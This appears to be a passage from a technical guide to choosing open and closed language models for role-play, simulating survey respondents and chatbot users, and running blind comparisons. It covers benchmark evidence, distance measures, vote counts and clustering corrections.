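Qwen3 models did better with each increase in size. At the top, though, GPT-5.1's lead over GPT-4.1 was smaller than the variation in scores between runs, and DeepSeek V3.2, the best open model, was close behind. General strength therefore helps rule out models that are much too weak, but hardly helps in choosing among the best.

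A larger model doesn't always score higher, even within one family. In FURINA's Chinese test, Qwen3 32B without reasoning scored 63.1, while the 235B version scored 60.0.

### Whether role-play benchmarks can be trusted

LLM judges supply most of these scores, and their agreement with people is only moderate.

| Benchmark | Judge | Check against people |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaArena | Three open models | Correlation of 0.68 |
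| FURINA | GPT-4.1 | Correlation of 0.63 |
| ARCANE | DeepSeek V4 Flash | People found 87% of its verdicts plausible |

A correlation of 0.68 means the judges' scores account for a little under half of the variation in people's scores. Combining three judges barely helped, since Qwen3 32B alone reached 0.67. ARCANE also reports a correlation of 0.96, but its annotators started from the judge's scores and adjusted them, which would make close agreement likely even if the judge were mediocre.

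Qwen3 32B and Mistral Small 3.2 also judged their own performances in PersonaArena, where they came fourth and fifth, just ahead of GPT-4o. They may have deserved those places, but a test with independent judges would be a better basis for choosing between one of them and another open model.

A judge of role-play must at least be able to tell characters apart. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2025) gave models two lines of dialogue and asked who had spoken the second, usually from a choice of four characters. The best model was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary dialogue, because *PersonaEval* included only cases that another model, Qwen-max, found hard. Real judges also see more than two lines. But the result is a good reason to have people check scenes in which several similar characters speak.

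Reward models do little better. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested them on pairs of role-play replies that people had compared. The best general reward model chose the preferred reply 70.6% of the time, and two did slightly worse than guessing. GPT-5, used as a judge, reached 67.6%. These were fairly clear cases, because annotators kept a pair only if one reply was better in some way and no worse in any other.

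Ding and colleagues' own reward model, trained on role-play, reached 88.3%. People's preferences in role-play are therefore predictable, but a model has to learn them from role-play examples. Some of the reward model's advantage may come from learning the same annotation criteria that the test used. Ding and colleagues didn't test Arena's AutoEvals, but their results are a reason not to assume that AutoEvals' general predictions apply to role-play.

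Automatic scores can still detect a large improvement. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a training method that raised the automatic scores of three small open models. Five PhD students then compared performances by the trained and original versions of each model in the same 20 scenes, and preferred the trained version 70% of the time.

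### Whether two benchmarks agree

FURINA's English test and PersonaArena both rank Qwen3 32B above Qwen3 8B, and Qwen3 8B above Llama 3.1 8B. FURINA and the villain test both rank DeepSeek R1 above DeepSeek V3. These agreements are encouraging, but they mostly involve models that differ clearly in size or general ability.

Benchmarks give conflicting results for CoSER-70B, an open model made for role-play. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports that it scored 93.5% on LifeChoice, in which models choose the decision a character made in a novel, and that it beat GPT-4o on some measures. But in FURINA's English test, CoSER-70B scored only 9.5, compared with 24.7 for GPT-4o and 12.3 for the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B.

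Choosing a character's decision from a list requires understanding the character, but not being able to converse as him. FURINA tests conversation, so it is closer to what the medical school needs. The CoSER and ARCANE results show that special training can help a lot with one kind of role-play and not at all with another. Anyone choosing a "role-play model" should therefore check that it has done well on the kind they need.

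### Votes and usage from people who role-play

An arena could avoid some of these problems by collecting votes from people who are already talking to a character. *Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) collected votes in Joyland, an app for conversations with characters, and T-Box, an app that helps with practical tasks. One app supplied 493,094 of the 501,003 comparisons, and its conversations averaged 9.3 turns. The researchers don't name it in their table, but it is almost certainly Joyland, since practical requests usually need fewer turns. If so, this general ranking mainly measures preferences in character chat.

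These voters have much more context than most Arena visitors, but they still compare only the next reply. The app interrupts a conversation, shows replies from two or three models and asks the user to choose. A model can win with a lively answer even if it would lose track of the character over the next ten turns. Wang and colleagues also removed refusals before calculating the scores, so a model that often refused to play a liar would not rank lower for it, although the medical school would notice the refusals at once.

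Usage figures, by contrast, measure how much people use a model. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and Clark, 2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers and users access to many models, and found that role-play made up 52% of the use of open models there. But these figures cover only OpenRouter's customers and leave out people who run a model on their own machines. Counting tokens also gives long conversations more weight. A model may be popular because it is cheap or rarely refuses, which could be good reasons to choose it but don't show that it plays roles well.

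### Making a shortlist for role-play

A buyer can use a general ranking to drop models that are far behind, then compare the rest on role-play results that match the intended use. For the medical school, the best evidence would come from tests with invented characters, long conversations in the students' language, and roles that require evasion. No benchmark here covers all of these, so the school would still have to try a few candidates with its own patient character.

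The school should also check which versions the benchmarks tested. GLM-4.6 came first at playing villains in 2025, but Z.ai's newer GLM 5.3 may have had different safety training. The weights of GLM-4.6 are public, so the school can test both.

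## Using rankings to choose a model for simulating people

A political scientist who has a model answer a questionnaire as a thousand voters needs the answers real voters would give, including the mistaken and half-hearted ones, in the right proportions. Arena votes don't show which model does this, because each vote compares single answers, and the proportions are visible only across many answers.

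Suppose 60% of a city's voters want to ban cars from the centre and 40% don't, and a researcher uses two models to simulate a thousand of them. The first model answers yes for every voter. The second answers yes for 600, picked at random, and no for the rest. If she could check each simulated voter against the real one, the first model would be correct for about 600 and the second for about 520, since 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A test that counts correct answers would therefore rank the first model higher, even though its results would show every voter supporting the ban and the second model's would show the real 60–40 split.

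### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

The usual measure of this kind of error is the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × Σ |p − q|

For each possible answer, p is the share of real people who give it and q is the share of simulated people who do. The sum covers all the answers. The table applies the formula to the car question.

| Simulated answers | Yes | No | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
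| Always the likelier answer | 100% | 0% | 0.4 |
| A coin toss for each voter | 50% | 50% | 0.1 |
| The real proportions | 60% | 40% | 0 |

A distance of 0.4 means she would have to change 400 of the thousand answers to match the population. She would get closer by tossing a coin for each voter than by always giving the most common answer.

This distance ignores the order of the answers, so on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", it treats a miss by one step the same as a miss by three. Some researchers therefore also use the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the number of steps. If 40% of the simulated answers are one step off, the Wasserstein distance is 0.4, and if they are three steps off, it is 1.2.

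### SimBench

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, used total variation distance to test 45 models on 20 sets of human data, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and risky choices. Each model had to reproduce how a group of people had divided between the possible answers. The score was

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / average distance of an even split)

A perfect match scores 100, and a model that does no better than dividing the answers evenly scores 0. The average covers all questions in a dataset. If that average were 0.25, always answering yes to the car question would score −60, and predicting 70% yes would score 60.

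Many of the models came in two versions, base and instruction-tuned. A base model has only learned to continue text, such as news articles and forum posts. Instruction tuning trains it to follow requests and give the kind of answers people prefer, which produces the chat models that arenas rank. The table gives some of the scores.

| Model | Tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 40.8 | – |
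| DeepSeek R1 | 34.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 27.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 23.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −12.0 | – |
| OLMo 2 7B | −21.4 | – |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, and DeepSeek R1 had the highest of any open-weight model. Ten models scored below zero, so a researcher using one of them would have done better to assume an even split. Within a family, scores generally rose with size, and each doubling in size added roughly the same number of points. More reasoning made little difference, lowering Claude's score from 40.8 to 39.5 and raising the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.8 to 29.0.

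Models did best on ordinary survey questions about opinions, and worse on choices such as gambles and moral dilemmas. On questions about manipulating others or believing in conspiracies, even the best models often did worse than simply predicting that responses would be split evenly among the options. Tuning may discourage models from expressing agreement with such things, much as it may make them worse at playing villains.

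For eight of the models, Hu and colleagues also found that SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam), 0.71 with Arena scores and 0.48 with a mathematics competition. This suggests that broad knowledge is a better guide to simulation than popularity with voters. But with only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.94 for Arena scores and from about 0.7 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro.

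Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The gain shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divided questions tuning lowered the scores. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are evenly split. The gain disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76 to 24. The car question, at 60 to 40, has an entropy of 0.97, so a base model would probably do better on it.

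### Predicting percentages and playing respondents

SimBench asked tuned models to state directly what percentage of people would choose each answer. Many researchers instead have a model answer as one person after another and then count the answers. A model can predict the percentages well but still be bad at this kind of simulation.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared the two tasks using base and tuned versions of three open-weight models and 59 questions about the economy from a survey by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center. When playing respondents, the models answered in their own words, and an LLM judge sorted the replies into the survey's four options. The table shows the average distance from the real answers.

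| Model | Percentages, base | Percentages, tuned | Respondents, base | Respondents, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

An even split had a distance of 0.271. By this measure, the base models played respondents about as accurately as an even split, and the tuned models did much worse. Two of the three tuned models were better than their base versions at predicting percentages, though. By the Wasserstein distance, the base models played respondents clearly better than an even split, scoring 0.42 to 0.46 against its 0.58, so their errors tended to fall close to the right answers.

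A researcher who only needs the percentages should therefore ask a large tuned model. The tuned 32B model came closest among the open models, at 0.185, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.142. But percentages give her no individual answers to read, and nothing to use in a simulation where the people then talk to each other.

### Why tuned models lose variety

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of the calls.

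The same thing happened with survey questions. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 personas, each with six details such as age, income and party, and had it answer 100 opinion questions as each persona. The combined answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real ones. Asking GPT-4o once for the percentages, without personas, cut this to 0.22.

When asked the same question 50 times with the same persona, GPT-4o gave an identical answer every time in 57% of cases. A persona with six details stands for thousands of people who disagree, so one fixed answer can't represent them, even though a real person might also repeat herself. Copying the details of people who had taken the survey didn't help.

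A researcher can't easily restore the variety by raising the temperature either, which makes a model's less likely answers more common. For some of the simple targets, GPT-4o favoured one answer so strongly that a 70–30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, while OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

Preference training only partly explains why OLMo 2 became worse at following stated probabilities. Its developers released a version of the model from each training stage, so the researchers could see where the decline occurred.

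| Stage of OLMo 2 | Distance from the stated probabilities |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferred answers | 0.411 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

Training on example answers did almost as much damage as training on preferences. A tuned version of Mistral 7B, which its makers describe as trained on examples alone, also did much worse than its base version. Almost any model trained to be a good assistant is therefore likely to have lost some variety, whatever its Arena rank.

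Researchers who need individual answers from a tuned model can partly fix the problem by shuffling the order of the options and varying the wording from one persona to the next. When Jang and colleagues did this, the distance fell from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. The differences between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variety wasn't just noise.

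Averages can hide this loss. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that models reproduced people's preferences under different conditions reasonably well, but not how widely purchase quantities varied or how extreme some were. A shop could use such a model to see which of two offers customers prefer, but it could run out of stock if it also relied on the model to predict demand, because the simulation would leave out the few customers who buy twenty items at once.

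### How models portray social groups

Tuned and base models also make opposite errors about the differences between groups. When Grief-Albert and colleagues had models play Democrats, Republicans, Protestants and other groups, the tuned models exaggerated these differences to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%.

Suppose 65% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans support a new tax, a gap of 30 points. With the average distortion for each type of model, a tuned model would show a gap of about 60 points, twice the real one, and a base model would show about 21. The base models were also better at showing which groups resemble each other, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the tuned models.

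Predicting a group's response percentages is harder than predicting those of a whole population. Hu and colleagues tested this with five models on SimBench. On average, scores fell by almost 10 points when the group was defined by how religious its members were, 5 when it was defined by politics, and only 1 or 2 when it was defined by age or gender. The researchers chose questions on which groups differed most, so the drops on ordinary questions are probably smaller. But political scientists usually ask about such groups because they expect them to differ.

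### Simulated users

Companies also use models to simulate their customers, so that they can test a chatbot before real people use it. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim against choosing a model for this purpose by general ability. It concluded that better assistants make worse simulated users.

Their figures support the weaker claim that a stronger assistant wasn't reliably a better or worse simulated user. They scored simulators on six qualities, such as varied wording and sticking to the user's goal. GPT-4o scored higher than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of the six and lower on the other three. The larger of two Llama models also scored higher on three, two of them by tiny margins.

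Naous and colleagues also trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the users' side of 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. When GPT-4o helped simulated users with maths and programming, it scored 74.6% with users played by another copy of GPT-4o and 57.4% with users played by UserLM-8b. The researchers consider the lower score more realistic, but they didn't run the same tasks with real people, and an assistant may also fail because a simulated user explains the task badly.

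In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 models play the customers in the same tasks. The customer-service agent succeeded with 63.6% of the human participants. It did better with most general models, reaching 77.8% with some, because they were polite and gave all the details at once. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49% were polite and 1% had three words or fewer, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. The agent did worse with UserLM-8b and other specially trained models than with people, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following complex instructions.

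They also compared how closely each model resembled people with its Arena score. Among OpenAI's models, those with higher Arena scores tended to be better simulators, but in other families a higher score did not reliably indicate a better simulator.

A ranking of simulators may not carry over to another task either. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) sorted conversations by how the user behaved, then measured how far the mix of behaviours in simulated conversations was from the real mix. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of resemblance into an index out of 100. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) counted a conversation as valid if the simulated user covered the task, ended the conversation and was classified as human by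 at least one of three detectors.

| Simulator | Customer service, index | Coding chats, gap from real users | General chats, valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanLM-opinion (specially trained) | 46.9 | 0.247 | 0.2% |
| UserLM-8b (specially trained) | 62.0 | 0.349 | 13.0% |
| Best general open model | DeepSeek V3.1, 76.0 | Gemma 4 31B, 0.297 | Kimi K2.6, 4.0% |
| Real people | 92.7 | 0.028 | 80.2% |

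HumanLM-opinion matched the best closed models on coding chats, but it scored far below general models when playing a customer and produced almost no valid general chats. UserLM-8b was better than general models at ordinary chat and worse at playing a customer. UserLM-8b's result on coding chats may be inflated, because Mehri and colleagues drew their test conversations from the same collection as its training data.

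Larger models weren't always better at simulating users. In the coding chats, Llama 3.1 8B came closer to real users than Llama 3.3 70B did, although larger Gemma models beat smaller ones. Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were the best general-purpose open models, and both beat several closed ones.

Gul and colleagues released a successor, UserLM-2.0, built from Llama 3.1 8B. They rewarded it for covering the task and for fooling a detector they kept retraining. It produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best general model. A company would need about two attempts with UserLM-2.0 for each usable conversation, compared with 25 with Kimi K2.6. UserLM-2.0 had an advantage because its makers trained and tested it on the same collection of chats and used similar detectors for both. When tasks had seven separate requirements, the share of its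 conversations that were valid fell to 13%.

A model can also judge like people without writing like them. In *AutoSim* (2026), a strong model rated search results, and its ratings put search systems in nearly the same order as human assessors' ratings did. But when it played a user, it wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. A company could use this model's ratings to compare search engines, but its messages would be too long to test how an engine handles short, vague requests.

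### When simulated people interact

Errors can grow when simulated people respond to each other. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, but a player who betrays a cooperating partner gets 5 and the partner gets 0. The researchers described the same character in different formats, such as a plain statement or a fuller description.

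Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with the plain version and 23% of the time with the fuller description. A researcher could have concluded that such people nearly always cooperate or that they rarely do, depending on which description of the same character she used.

The effect also depended on the model. The largest difference between any two formats was 78 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek's consistency across formats is useful, but it doesn't show that real people would behave the same way.

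Interaction made most of these differences larger, with the exception of DeepSeek's, which shrank slightly. Changing the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against opponents that followed fixed rules, but by 75 when it played itself. One betrayal can provoke another, so a small change in how often a player betrays can end cooperation altogether.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models on five games with known human results. In one game, players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. Eight of the eleven models with usable results paid in about as much as people do in the first round, but none did by the last. A simulation can therefore start realistically and still diverge from human behaviour later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, swapping the order of the two options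 cut one model's cooperation by 58 points.

Running every simulated person on the same model can also create false agreement. In another game, 24 players had to settle on a shared name from a list of ten. They often agreed quickly, apparently because copies of one model tended to favour the same name. When Bin Tareaf gave each player the list in a different order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long for seven of the eight models. A researcher studying how customs spread might have mistaken this shared bias for negotiation.

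*Bias Cascade* (2026) found that whether simulations reproduced known social effects depended on the model and the wording of the prompt, but not on the number of simulated people or the background information they received.

### When knowledge matters more than variety

Some simulations depend more on general ability and others more on variety, which explains much of the apparent conflict between these results. SimBench tests how well a model predicts people's answers, and large tuned models do this better. A model playing respondents must also give the less common answers often enough, and tuning makes that harder.

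| Purpose | What matters most | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting how a population divides | Knowledge | A large tuned model, asked for percentages |
| Collecting separate answers from varied respondents | Variety | A base model |
| Testing a chatbot on ordinary conversations | Natural behaviour | A model trained on real users' messages |
| Testing an agent on tasks with detailed instructions | Following the instructions | A strong general model, checked against real users |
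| Watching people interact over many rounds | No ability that these tests identify | Games with known human results |

Arena can help with the first purpose by ruling out weak models, though a knowledge test is probably better for that. It helps little with the second, because it ranks chat models and people don't usually chat with base models. Open weights are an advantage for this second purpose, because anyone can download the base versions of Qwen3 14B and Olmo 3, while companies rarely release the base versions of their strongest closed models.

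Base models take more work to use because they continue a text instead of following a request. The researcher has to write the opening of an interview and let the model supply the respondent's next reply. A person or an LLM judge then has to sort the replies. The evidence for choosing base models comes mainly from American opinion surveys and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so it may not apply to much larger models or other countries.

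### Recalling published results

Contamination can mislead here too, because a model trained on text about an experiment may match that experiment's results without being able to predict those of a new one.

Bin Tareaf tested for this by changing the rules of well-known experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally, rejection leaves both with nothing. In the changed version, rejecting gave the second player 40 points, so that player would get more points by rejecting an offer of 37 and accepting one of 45.

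He then gave the models fixed offers from 10 to 50 points. Of the twelve, only the one trained for reasoning switched from rejecting to accepting where the new rule made it worthwhile. Two moved part of the way, and two moved in the wrong direction. Another switched where people do in the original game, which suggests it was repeating a known result. This test shows whether a model responds to a new incentive, but not whether it behaves like people, who might reject 45 points out of resentment.

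Survey results carry the same risk. The Pew questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used date from 2019, and the models were trained on text written years later. A model that predicts those answers well may have been trained on reports of them, or may be mixing opinions from several years. The political scientist can check by asking a few hundred real voters a new question. With 400 voters, a result of 60% would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way, which is precise enough to reject a model that predicts 75% but not one that predicts 63%.

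## Making the choice and justifying it

Suppose a business school wants to test whether a lesson on staying calm helps students get a better price from a hostile supplier. A model will play the supplier for 20 turns. The transcripts show how individual students performed, so they have to stay on the school's server, which has one graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. The school therefore needs an open-weight model, and it will have to explain its choice of model in its paper.

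### Write down the requirements

Before anyone looks at a ranking, the school should list what the supplier must do. Otherwise it may pick a famous model and then look for reasons to justify the choice.

| Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Keep the price limit secret | It admits that it would accept $90,000 |
| Stay hostile | It apologises, or gives the student advice |
| Concede only in exchange for something | It lowers the price because the student asked three times |
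| Remember the talks | It denies an offer it made ten turns ago |
| Keep to the brief | It invents a contract clause |
| Respond to good technique | It never moves, however well the student negotiates |

Even rare failures add up over 20 turns. If a model breaks character in 2% of its turns, and the failures are independent, it will do so at least once in 33% of 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.98²⁰). To keep that figure below 5%, it can break character in only about one turn in 400.

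Winning negotiations isn't on the list of requirements. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) ranked models by the value of the deals they reached in negotiations adapted from MBA courses, and a leading model did at least as well as trained business students. But a supplier that beats everyone would be useless in this experiment, because the lesson could make no difference to the price. Zhu and colleagues also found that adding extra steps around a model helped weak and middling models a lot and the strongest ones much less. A school with a small model should therefore work on the model's instructions before buying more hardware.

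### Exclude models the school can't use

Practical constraints rule out most open models. Arena's leaderboards can now show each model's maximum context (the amount of text it can take in at once) as well as its licence and price, according to Arena's *March 2026* (2026).

Cohere's open-weight models on the leaderboard have a licence that forbids commercial use, which may rule them out for a school that charges for the course.

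**Memory.** At two bytes per parameter, GLM-5.2 needs about 1,500 gigabytes, so it won't fit. Published hardware lists can help with less obvious cases. *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters* reports running gpt-oss-120b on one Nvidia H100 card and Llama 3.3 70B on one A100. An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes, but the Llama model needs 140 at two bytes per parameter, so the researchers must have compressed it or kept part of it off the card.

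**Language.** The students negotiate in English, which every candidate here handles, so this requirement excludes none of them.

A 2,000-token brief and 40 messages of 150 tokens each add up to 8,000 tokens. Arena lists a maximum context of about 8,200 tokens for Google's older Gemma 2 models, which leaves almost no room for longer replies.

### Make a shortlist from the nearest category

Arena has no ranking for hostile negotiators, so the school has to use the category closest to a long conversation. The table shows Arena results in that category from mid-November 2026 for three models that fit on the school's card.

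| Model | Memory needed | Score | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 62 GB | 1,465 ± 17 | 23 to 115 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 52 GB | 1,448 ± 17 | 56 to 138 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Fits in its published format | 1,326 ± 9 | 216 to 271 |

The two Gemma models are tied, since they are 17 points apart and their intervals overlap. gpt-oss-120b is 139 points behind the larger Gemma model and would be expected to lose about 69 of 100 votes to it. It still deserves a trial, rather than being dropped for its rank, because it did well in Mehri and colleagues' test of simulated users, a task closer to playing a supplier than answering questions is.

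The school needn't add a model just because its makers trained it for role-play. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) compared 16 models in interactive role-play and placed the general-purpose GLM-5.1 in the leading group, above two role-play specialists, MiniMax-M2-her and CoSER-70B. Reasoning benchmarks aren't enough to make the choice either. *SocialArena* (2026) tested social intelligence and found GLM-5 far behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the two perform comparably on some technical benchmarks.

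### Predicting a ranking from the prompt

Even in the nearest category, most conversations have nothing to do with negotiation. A narrower category would need more votes than Arena can easily collect. For example, only 0.6% of Arena's prompts are about SQL, a language for querying databases. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on such prompts, so Arena would have to collect around a million votes in all.

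Their method predicts the ranking instead. It gives each model a Bradley-Terry score that depends on the prompt, z:

log-odds of a win for i = s_i(z) − s_j(z)

To learn these scores, the researchers replaced the part of small open models that chooses the next word with one that outputs a score for every ranked model. They trained these modified models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models. If o1-mini tends to win on arithmetic and lose on horror stories, the system learns to score it higher for arithmetic prompts than for horror story prompts. The system needs only the prompt as input, so nobody has to collect answers to a new prompt before scoring the models on it.

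The school could enter 200 opening messages from past negotiations. The system would predict the win rate for every pair of models on each message, and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all these predictions would give a single ranking for the whole set. When the researchers tried this on Chinese and maths prompts, the ranking settled after 100 to 250 prompts and was close to the ranking from real votes.

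Prompt-to-Leaderboard also predicted unseen votes much better than the overall ranking did. The researchers then used it as a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. Their best router ranked first on Arena in January 2025, with 1,389 points against 1,364 for the best single model. That lead means about 54 wins in 100, so choosing a model for each prompt helped only slightly on average. A router also scored higher than any model it could choose from on LiveBench, a test with right answers.

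Arena released its own router, Max, in February 2026, and *Introducing Max* reports that a version of it came first with 1,500 points. A router is a poor choice for the school because it might send the twelfth turn to a different model and change the supplier's personality halfway through.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard has other limits for this purpose. It was trained on votes from Arena, so it predicts what Arena's voters would like. A good first reply doesn't show that a model will stay hostile for 20 turns. The version from early 2025 can't rank Gemma 4, which came out later, unless someone retrains it on newer votes. Arena's visitors ask about maths far more often than they ask for a hostile supplier, so Prompt-to-Leaderboard's predictions for the supplier are probably less reliable.

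### Leaderboards that users define

Another approach is to reweight existing votes. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models into 400 narrow topics and grouped these into 53 categories. About 30% of the prompts concerned software and AI development. Their tool lets a user select the relevant categories, double the weight of some, and see how the ranking changes. The school might combine fiction writing with communication and relationships, and leave out software.

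A model's rank can depend heavily on the category chosen. The ranking for data processing correlated only 0.60 with the overall ranking. No Claude model was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, an open-weight model, was 19th overall but first in mathematics.

Ten people with experience of AI models tried the tool in 45-minute sessions. They found it useful to read the prompts in a category, because some categories with promising names contained topics they didn't need. One participant saw a Kimi model with a 100% win rate in maths education and ignored the result because there were too few votes. Another added related categories to get a larger sample. The study shows that people can use such a tool sensibly, but it didn't test whether they went on to choose better models.

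Reweighting also can't improve the votes themselves. In maths battles with one right and one wrong answer, voters picked the right one only 74% of the time. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and voters still chose a winner in 79% of those battles. The tool also ranks models by win rate instead of Bradley-Terry scores, which matters most in small categories.

Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose categories that reflect narrow goals or their organisation's biases. A user could also keep changing the weights until a favourite model comes first. The school can prevent this by writing down its categories and weights before it sees any results.

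### Test the shortlist on the real task

A small pilot can rule out unsuitable models with little work. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes one for a study that needed a model to play vulnerable users. The researchers had seven models play each character in short trial conversations. Two researchers then checked whether the models stayed in character and whether they refused sensitive topics, and the team chose Gemini 2.5 Flash.

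The school should run all 20 turns, because a model may only start apologising near the end. Twenty conversations per model would be enough to expose frequent failures but not to prove that a model is reliable, since one with no failures in 20 could still fail in up to 14% of conversations. Suppose Gemma 4 26B A4B reveals its secret limit in six of its 20 conversations. The school drops it, leaving Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b.

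A blind test can then compare these two. *HAL* (2026) offers a format that suits role-play. Participants played a doctor and talked to two chatbots acting as patients, then chose the one that seemed more human. For the school, each student would negotiate with both models under the following rules:

1. Both models get the same brief, system prompt and settings, and the student doesn't know which is which.
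2. Half the students start with one model and half with the other, because people negotiate better on the second attempt.
3. The student chooses the more convincing hostile supplier, or declares a tie.
4. A teacher who doesn't know the models' names checks each transcript for the failures in the table of requirements.
5. None of these students takes part in the later experiment.

The teacher's check is necessary because a student may enjoy talking to a supplier that gives away its price limit.

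### How many votes the test needs

The number of votes depends on the smallest lead the school wants to detect. The usual formula is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

In this formula, n is the number of decisive votes and p is the better model's true win rate. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the models are equally good, the test will wrongly show a winner 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the better model's lead when its true win rate is p. For a win rate of 60%, the formula gives (0.98 + 0.41)² / 0.01, or about 194 decisive votes.

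| True win rate | Lead in Arena points | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 147 | about 50 |
| 65% | 108 | about 85 |
| 60% | 70 | about 200 |
| 55% | 35 | about 800 |
| 52.6% | 18 | about 2,900 |

*SocialArena* collected 50 to 80 battles for each pair of models. The battles for a single pair can reveal a difference only if one model wins about 65% of the time or more. The overall ranking is more precise because it combines 105 pairs, and at least three people judged each battle.

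Most test users don't have time to collect enough votes to detect a small lead. In *HAL*, where each conversation had at least two turns, the median decision took 3 minutes and 24 seconds. At the same pace, comparing two 20-turn negotiations would take about 34 minutes, so 200 votes would take about 113 hours, and 2,900 votes would take more than 1,600 hours. The school decides that a lead smaller than 60 to 40 wouldn't affect its choice, so it plans for 200 votes.

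Ties increase the number of comparisons the school needs. Jung and colleagues found that 27.5% of the Arena votes they analysed were for a tie or for both answers being bad. If 30% of the school's comparisons end in a tie, it needs about 286 comparisons to get 200 decisive votes. It should also report the ties, because a 60% win rate means less if most students saw no difference.

### Why votes on one scenario aren't independent

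The formula assumes that each vote adds new information. Suppose all 200 students negotiate over the same shipment of steel, and the brief lets the supplier bluff about a rival buyer. If Gemma bluffs well, it may win most of the votes and still be worse at negotiating over office rents or late deliveries. More votes on the steel scenario would measure its lead there more precisely, but they wouldn't show how well it negotiates in other scenarios.

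A standard correction gives the number of independent votes that a clustered sample is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

m is the number of votes per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between votes on the same scenario. The table assumes a correlation of 0.2, which the school would have to estimate from its own results.

| Votes | Scenarios | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 200 |
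| 200 | 20 | 71 |
| 200 | 1 | 5 |
| 240 | 120 | 200 |

The last row is a practical plan, with two decisive votes on each of 120 scenarios. Those 240 votes carry as much information as 200 independent ones. If 30% of comparisons end in ties, collecting them takes about 340 comparisons. The scenarios need to differ in substance, because changing only the price in a steel deal gives almost the same scenario.

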